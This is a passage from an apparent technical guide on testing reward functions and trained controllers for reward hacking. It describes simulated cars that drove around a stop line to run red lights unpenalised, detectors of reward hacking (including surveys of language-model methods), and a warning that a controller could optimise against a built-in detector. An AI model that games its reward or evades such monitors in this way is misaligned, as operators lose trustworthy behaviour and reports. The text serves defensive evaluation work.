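Potential-based shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number don't change the coefficient if all the runs start from the same conditions and continue indefinitely. The method also needs only a ranking, not a "correct" reward to compare with.

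The 2025 paper tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning, using the hungry agent task that Booth and colleagues had given their experts. Participants saw 12 ranked runs and chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better controllers 65% of the time when they had only the formulas, and 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient. They also found the work less demanding with the coefficient. Participants didn't have to rank the runs themselves because the ranking came from the task's true score. A real operator's ranking would take time and contain mistakes.

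In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Participants saw 15 pairs of video clips in which one of the researchers had chosen the better landing. Each time they changed the weights, all of them saw the return for each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Controllers trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

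The difference is large, but it comes from very few people. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, and one perfect reward and four useless ones would produce the control group's figures. The coefficient also saved little work, since people who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore also used a program to find the reward. Their objective, Soft-TAC, replaces the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns, which standard training methods can maximise. On three simulated tasks, this approach did as well as or better than the usual method of learning rewards from preferences.

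### Distances between reward functions

Other measures compare two reward functions directly. Two functions can give very different numbers and still lead to the same behaviour. A useful distance therefore has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour, which subtracting one function from the other would not do.

EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, ignores potential-based shaping and positive rescaling. It adjusts both rewards to cancel any shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between them over a chosen distribution of states, actions and next states. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. EPIC doesn't require a model of the plant, so it may give weight to transitions the plant could never make.

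Unlike EPIC, STARC, a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues published later, uses a model of the plant. It ignores everything EPIC ignores and also any change that leaves the expected reward of each action the same. If 1% of requests are late at the middle speed, a penalty of 100 for each late request has the same expected value as a penalty of 1 for every request, so STARC treats the two as identical, while EPIC does not. When traffic changes that percentage, the expected penalties differ, so a STARC distance is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. STARC also has a proven upper bound on how much true reward a controller can lose by optimising the other reward function, relative to the gap between the best and worst possible behaviour.

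That last condition can hide a mistake that an operator would care about. For example, one version of the server's reward could have c = 1,000 and another c = 5,000.

| Penalty c | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1,040 | −85 | −100 |
| 5,000 | −5,040 | −125 | −100 |

With the three speeds weighted equally, the correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is about 0.009, because both rewards score the slow speed far below the other two. A STARC distance would also be small. Yet the best speed changes from middle to fast, which raises power use by a third, or 25 W. The guarantee holds despite this unnecessary power use, because running fast loses only 15 of a possible 955 points under the first reward.

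Both distances also need a trusted reward for comparison, as Muslimani and colleagues point out, and a designer starting from nothing doesn't have one. The distances are more useful for checking that a simplified or rewritten reward still matches the old one.

### Behaviour nobody thought to compare

All the checks that compare runs depend on someone supplying the runs, so they can miss behaviour that nobody thought to include. Some of the Tartu cars behaved in a way their designers had not considered. Their reward penalised crossing a stop line while the light was red, but on the map each stop line covered only the lane entering the junction. These cars steered into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and drove through the red light without a penalty.

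The rewards would have been easy to compare. A car that waits at the light reaches its next waypoint late, while a car that drives around the stop line reaches it early and incurs only small deductions for leaving its lane. But a designer who pictured "running a red light" would have pictured a car crossing the line, and the reward handles that case correctly.

Using a wider range of runs makes such gaps less likely. For the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the 2025 paper recommends runs that differ in kind, and it obtained them from controllers partly trained on different rewards. This requires some training, though far less than a finished controller does. Solving a small model of the system exactly is more thorough, because it finds the best behaviour for a reward even if nobody has thought of it. However, the model has to include the relevant details, and a model of Tartu with stop lines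 across the whole road would not have revealed the detour.

Abouelazm and colleagues consider it impractical to look for loopholes by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and suggest starting from programs that generate dangerous traffic situations. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates another part of the work by writing the reward as a small automaton and having a program verify statements about it, for instance that other terms can't make up for a loss of safety reward. The program checks every behaviour in the model, but a person still has to think of the statements.

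Sisask and colleagues discovered only after training, which took 8 to 10 days per model, that some cars were going around the line. They reviewed 110 red-light violations by hand, and about 16% involved this detour.

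## Testing the trained controller before and during release

Checks on a reward formula will always miss some faults, such as the Tartu cars' detour, so a team also has to test the trained controller. It can start with tests that need only a simulator and end with those that affect real users.

### Measures outside the reward

The simplest test is to report each term of the reward separately, in its own units, along with some measures that the reward leaves out, because very different behaviour can produce the same return. Suppose the invented server's reward subtracts power and a penalty of 30 for each late request. A controller that always runs at the middle speed then scores −75.3 per step, and so does one that runs slow for 82% of requests and fast for the rest. The first uses 75 W and makes 1% of requests late, while the second uses about 51 W and makes 82% late.

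Useful outside measures for the server include the slowest 1% of response times, the number of requests that never finish and how often the speed changes. The team should also split the results by customer and by hour. In Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru's scheduler, the class-blind controllers had the lowest overall miss rate but missed the most critical tasks.

A measure outside the reward becomes less independent once engineers use it to choose between controllers. If they train fifty controllers and keep the one with the fewest unfinished requests, they are in effect optimizing for that count too. It helps to leave at least one measure unused until the final decision.

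### Retraining with other weights, larger networks and more time

The next test checks whether slightly different weights would suddenly change the behaviour. The team halves and doubles each weight, retrains the controller instead of rescoring old runs, and compares the results on each separate measure. A jump close to the chosen weights, like the invented server's jump from 40 W to 100 W, is a warning because a modest change in workload could have the same effect at the next retraining.

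Each setting needs several random seeds, or the team may mistake a bad training run for the effect of a weight. Testing two changes to each of three weights, with three seeds per change, takes 18 runs. Kumar's radio controller trains in about 14 minutes, so 18 runs would take around four hours on one processor core. The Tartu models took 8 to 10 days each, so 18 runs in a row would take five to six months. A team whose model takes that long to train probably has time to vary only the one or two weights it is least sure of.

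The team should also train a network larger than the one it plans to release, and train it for longer. In four of the nine cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the true reward fell abruptly as networks grew. The controllers they chose as trustworthy references ranged from one layer of four units to two layers of 96, so a size that is safe with one reward may not be safe with another. During longer training, the team can save copies of the controller and score each on the outside measures. If the proxy reward keeps rising while those measures get worse, an earlier copy may be better to release. Finding no abrupt drop is only moderately reassuring, because one could still occur at an untested size.

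### Searching for high reward and poor results

A controller can do well on average and still exploit its reward in particular situations. To find these situations, the team runs the controller through thousands of simulated scenarios and looks for those with a high reward but a poor result on an independent measure.

Almost any controller earns a high reward in an easy scenario, such as a quiet night, so the team should run the old controller through the same scenarios for comparison. The suspicious cases are those where the new controller earns more reward than the old one but does worse on the independent measure. Skalse and colleagues use the same pattern to define a hackable pair of rewards, and here it is applied to two actual controllers. A search program can look for scenarios that maximize the gap between the reward and the independent measure, much as He and Dragan's program looked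 for roads that exposed a faulty reward.

The measure has to work differently from the reward. For the Tartu cars, counting every car that entered the junction on red, from any lane, would have detected the detour, whereas counting stop lines crossed on red would have missed it for the same reason the reward did.

### Estimating performance from old logs

A simulator may be wrong, so the team may also want evidence from the real system before handing over control. Off-policy evaluation uses logs of the old controller to estimate how the new one would have performed. A standard method, importance sampling, gives each logged run a weight w and averages w × return over all the runs:

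w = product over all steps of (chance that the new controller takes the logged action) / (chance that the old controller took it)

Runs that resemble the new controller's behaviour therefore count for more. Suppose the old controller chose the server's speed at random, fast for 90% of requests and middle for 10%, and the new one always chooses middle. If requests are independent, the team can weight them one at a time. A log of 10,000 requests has about 1,000 at the middle speed, of which about 10 were late. The estimate is 1% late, give or take about 0.3 percentage points, precise enough to compare with the 2% limit. If the old controller had used the middle speed for only 1% of requests, the log would contain about one late request at that speed, and the team couldn't tell a late rate of 1% from one of 2%.

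When earlier decisions affect later ones, as they do wherever queues build up, the method has to weight whole runs. Even a ten-step run matches the new controller only if the old one chose the middle speed at every step, which has a one in ten billion chance.

The method fails completely for actions that don't appear in the logs. Most old controllers always take the same action in a given situation, so the logs contain no data on the alternatives. The simple version of the formula can even make a controller that takes those alternatives look good. If the old controller never ran slow and the new one always does, every logged run gets a weight of zero and the estimated return is zero, which is the best possible score when all the rewards are penalties.

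The team can avoid the zero weights by fitting a model to the logs and testing the controller in that model, but the results then rely on guesses, which need checks like the unit tests Luo and colleagues wrote for their cooling model. A better remedy is to first have the old controller try some safe alternatives at random for a few weeks. The team should also report how much of the log contributed to each estimate.

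### Comparing a new controller with a trusted one

If the team already has a controller it trusts, it can measure how differently the new one acts. Pan and colleagues built several detectors this way. They ran the new controller and, at every tenth step in traffic or every step in the epidemic, compared its probabilities for each action with the trusted controller's probabilities in the same situation. One of their two measures is the Hellinger distance, which for a list of possible actions is

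½ × Σ (√p − √q)²

p and q are the two controllers' probabilities for an action, and the sum runs over all actions. The distance is 0 if the controllers behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. If one controller runs the server at middle speed 90% of the time and fast 10%, and the other does the reverse, the distance is 0.4. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each controller's probabilities with the average of the two. A detector summarises a run by the mean distance or by the range, which is the largest distance minus the smallest.

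The detectors were evaluated by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic controller a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%.

| Task | Problematic controllers | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
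|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging road, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging road, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging road, wrong quantity | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong quantity | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. The two based on means do better when the weights or the scope are wrong, and the one based on the range does better when the quantity is wrong. An epidemic controller that tightens restrictions too early but otherwise behaves normally would differ sharply from the trusted one on only a few days. That would hardly change the mean but would widen the range, which may explain the 88.1%. It is hard to choose a detector by the kind of fault, because an engineer who knew which kind to expect would probably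 have fixed it already.

The scores are also less precise than they look. In the first task, 7 problematic and 3 acceptable controllers make only 21 pairs, so a score of 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. Each acceptable controller appears in a third of the pairs, so relabelling one could change the score a lot. One author assigned all the labels and left out ambiguous controllers, which probably made the task easier. The paper also reports each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problems caught. In 5 of the 15 combinations of task and detector, that score is no better than a detector would get by calling every controller problematic.

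A large distance between the old and new controllers' actions doesn't show which controller is better. Training is usually meant to improve on the old controller, so a good new one should act differently too. The detectors are therefore best used to pick out moments for a person to review. Pan and colleagues suggest that designers could also build a detector into the training objective, but warn that the controller would then be optimising against it.

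### Newer detectors

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combine six detectors and report a precision of 78.4% (the share of alarms that were right) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of hacked episodes that raised an alarm). The study covers 15,247 training episodes in games, simulated robots and other test tasks.

The study's design is weaker than its size suggests. Experts labelled only 2,156 of the episodes, and the detectors labelled the other 13,091. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and base their accuracy figures on the expert labels alone. But two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, and removing either one hurt the combined result more than removing any of the other four. An operator who could measure the true objective throughout training would have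 little need for a detector.

Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Fifteen tasks, five algorithms and ten seeds would make 750 training runs with about 20 episodes each, yet the paper reports that hacking usually begins between episodes 200 and 800. These figures are consistent only if the study kept a small sample of each run's episodes or made far fewer runs.

Even if the accuracy figures are right, they wouldn't carry over to a system where hacking is rare. The experts found hacking in 21.3% of their episodes. At that rate, the reported precision and recall imply false alarms in about 6% of normal episodes. If only 1% of a live controller's episodes involved hacking, roughly seven in eight alarms would be false.

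Most other recent detectors are for language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that simple checks on a model's output are too easy to game, and describes methods that look for unusual patterns inside the model or its reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one model to exploit a fixed reward model and another to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The recognition step doesn't transfer to most controllers, because a hand-written formula for delay and power has no internal activity to examine. The exploitation step does transfer, but it amounts to the retraining test above, which trains hard on the written reward and examines the result.

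### Shadow mode and partial release

In shadow mode, the new controller receives live data and computes its actions, but the old controller still controls the system. This can expose faults that don't show up in simulation, such as missing sensor readings, values in the wrong units or decisions that arrive too late. The network-card controller that took 450 microseconds to make a decision due within 2 microseconds would have failed this test almost immediately. Engineers can also review the cases where the two controllers' actions differ most.

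Shadow mode can't show what the new controller's actions would have led to. If the new controller would have run a server slowly at 9:00, the resulting queue never forms, and from then on it responds to situations the old controller created. A controller that exploits its reward over many steps can therefore look harmless in this test.

The team then lets the new controller run part of the system, with the old one ready to take over. Comparing the two parts can be misleading if one controller can shift work to the other's part. Suppose ten of a hundred servers get the new controller and a load balancer sends each request to the server with the shortest queue. If the new controller runs its servers slowly, their queues grow and the balancer sends more requests to the other ninety. The ten then save power partly because the others do more work, which the team would see only by measuring all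 hundred. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by having each controller run the whole cooling plant on alternate days.

The trigger for switching back to the old controller should include a measure that isn't part of the reward, for the same reason as in the first test. The team should rehearse the switch, because the old controller may take over with a queue or a temperature that it has never had to handle. A trial without incidents doesn't prove much about rare failures. After 90 days without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 30 days, at the 95% confidence level.

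### Keeping a record of the objective

These results are less useful if nobody records which reward they apply to. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard document for this purpose and recommended it for outside oversight of safety-critical systems. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) describes the document's six sections: system details, the intent of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, implementation, evaluation and maintenance.

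Designers list each measure in the reward, where it came from, how they measure it and how they chose the scaling between terms. The list also includes any measures they used for tuning that aren't in the reward formula. A separate list covers oversight metrics, which still need monitoring, and explains why each was left out of the reward. Designers also describe known cases of reward hacking in the same field and how their system avoids them.

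The maintenance section gives the date of the next review, lists the events that would bring it forward, and logs every change with its reason. For the invented server, it might record that the 2% limit comes from a customer contract and that engineers chose c = 100 because any value between about 35.4 and 2,500 selects the middle speed. A rise in the power used at middle speed could trigger an early review, because it raises the lower end of that range.

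The document also covers how a released system changes its surroundings. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of Los Gatos, California, where route-planning software sent drivers down suburban shortcuts that then became congested. Engineers who retrain a controller on data from such a period are training it partly on the effects of its earlier decisions.

There is little sign that companies use Reward Reports. The published examples cover a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and Project Flow, the traffic simulator that Pan and colleagues used. The framework's proposers wrote these examples, with help from the chatbot's designers on the chatbot report. The Reward Reports website lists no organisation that has adopted the form. Hugging Face's online course does cover it, in *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, where Nathan Lambert, one of the proposers, writes that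 the work of documenting private companies' systems falls on the public. Outsiders can describe what a system seems to do, but they usually can't supply its reward weights.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring part of such a record. Providers of "high-risk" systems must prepare a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its contents, which include "what the system is designed to optimise for", the main design choices and assumptions, signed test reports, why the performance metrics are appropriate, and later changes to the system. A provider would find it hard to complete this file for a learned controller without describing the reward.

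For critical infrastructure, the provider normally assesses its own compliance, without an outside body reviewing its description of the objective. The list also doesn't require a test of whether the weights lead to the intended behaviour.

Many controllers in this field may also fall outside the high-risk category. The Act as adopted in 2024 covers critical infrastructure only where the AI is a safety component, in areas such as road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to narrow the meaning of "safety component". Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation" or service efficiency no longer count, unless their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A controller that saves power on ordinary office servers is almost certainly exempt. One that puts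 mobile base stations to sleep is harder to classify, because poor coverage could block emergency calls. It is also unclear whether a controller that maximises a faulty reward exactly as designed is malfunctioning.

None of these duties apply yet. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards on how to comply were late. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Machinery is now covered by its own regulation, and the Commission must add matching requirements to it by that same date.

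Even then, the rules will largely exempt controllers already in use. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system that enters service before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities are treated separately. An operator who retrains a controller with new reward weights in 2028 would have to decide whether that is a significant design change.
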